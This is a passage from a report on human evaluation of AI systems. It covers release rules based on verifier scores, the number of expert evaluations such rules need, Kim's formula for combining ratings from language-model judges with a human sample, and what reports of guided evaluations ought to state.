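The verifier's scores alone were not good enough for deciding which answers to release. Releasing an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 led to an error rate of 5.7 percent. Requiring three perfect scores in a row released no wrong answers, but it released only 1.3 percent of all answers.

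The number of evaluations needed also depends on how far a rule's error rate is below the limit. In simulations with a limit of 10 percent, a rule with an error rate of 5 percent needed 600 evaluations, and one with an error rate of 9 percent needed 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this steep increase. On 1,676 especially hard financial questions, 800 evaluations were never enough to approve a rule under a 5 percent limit, but were enough in 22 of 30 repetitions under a 10 percent limit.

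The "expert evaluations" in this study came from the benchmark's answer key and a grading program, which the researchers corrected with help from an AI coding tool, rather than from a panel of experts. The guarantee assumes that the expert is always right. If real experts accepted a fifth of the wrong answers, a rule with a true error rate of 6 percent would appear to have one of 4.8 percent, and the method might approve it. The guarantee also applies only to questions like those in the pilot, and only while the system stays unchanged, so a new version of either model would require new evaluations.

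An organisation whose experts already review every answer can collect the evaluations as part of their normal work. If it has to commission 5,000 extra evaluations and then releases a quarter of its answers without review, it would have to handle another 20,000 questions before it had avoided 5,000 reviews.

### How many outputs should people review?

Estimating an average score takes fewer human reviews than approving a release rule, especially if a language model can do part of the grading. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) has a language model rate every output and people rate a random sample. The estimate is the model's average rating, corrected by the average difference between human and model ratings in the sample. If the model's average is 80 percent and people rate the sampled outputs 6 points lower on average than the model, the estimate is 74 percent.

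The number of human reviews needed depends on R², the squared correlation between the human ratings and what the model's ratings predict. Let n* be the number of reviews that would give the desired precision without a model, and N the number of outputs that the model rates. Kim's variance formula then gives the number of human reviews as

n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − R²))

If n* is 200, R² is 0.7 and the model rates 2,000 outputs, 65 human reviews are enough. More model ratings would reduce that number only slightly, because it can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. A model that predicts human ratings poorly barely reduces the number of human reviews needed. With n* = 100 and R² = 0.1, people still have to review 92 outputs when the model rates 400.

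The tester has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and an estimate that is too high makes the sample too small. If R² is really 0.5 in the first example, the 65 reviews are equivalent to only about 125 reviews instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

People should review more of the outputs for which the model predicts human ratings less accurately. Suppose R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 outputs and 0.3 for the rest. Kim calculates that 33 reviews of the more predictable half and 61 of the other half, 94 in all, match the precision of 200 ordinary reviews. Reviewing 150 outputs from the more predictable half and 45 from the other would take 195 reviews to reach about the same precision.

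*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Kim's formula can help decide how large the sample should be, but it treats human ratings as the gold standard and doesn't correct for reviewers' mistakes.

Having people regrade finished outputs also doesn't replace guided runs with real experts, because the experts' comments would have led to different outputs. The same formula could determine how large that part of the study should be, using results with the stand-in to predict results with a real expert. But the medical study by Bean and colleagues found no relationship between simulated and real patients' success at naming conditions. If R² is zero, runs with a stand-in save no expert time.

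### What a report should state

Reports often leave out basic facts about the people in an evaluation. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images and found that 49 gave a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, reports should give the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), existing standards give little guidance on describing how people and AI systems interacted, including what instructions people received and how they changed or accepted the outputs.

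A report on a guided evaluation should state:

- What the expert knew. This includes any answer key, reference solution or requirement that the model couldn't see. If a language model played the expert, readers also need its version and full prompt, details that ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, requests for models that act as judges.
- The feedback text. Ideally the tester publishes every message. If that isn't possible, the instructions and a random sample of messages let readers judge how much of the answer the expert gave away.
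- The stopping rule. Readers need to know who or what ended each run, the maximum number of rounds, the limit on computation, and which answer counted when there were several.
- The number of interventions. The report should count approvals, rejections and corrections separately and show how they vary between tasks, since an average of one correction per task could mean ten corrections on every tenth task.
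- Expert time. This means the minutes spent on each task, including checks that found nothing wrong, and the time the expert would need to do the task alone.
- Tasks broken as well as rescued, with the same counts for two unguided runs.
- Unresolved cases. Some runs reach the last round without an accepted answer, and sometimes the expert abstains. If a model gets 60 of 100 tasks right and 10 wrong and leaves 30 unresolved, its accuracy is 86 percent on the resolved tasks but 60 percent on all of them.
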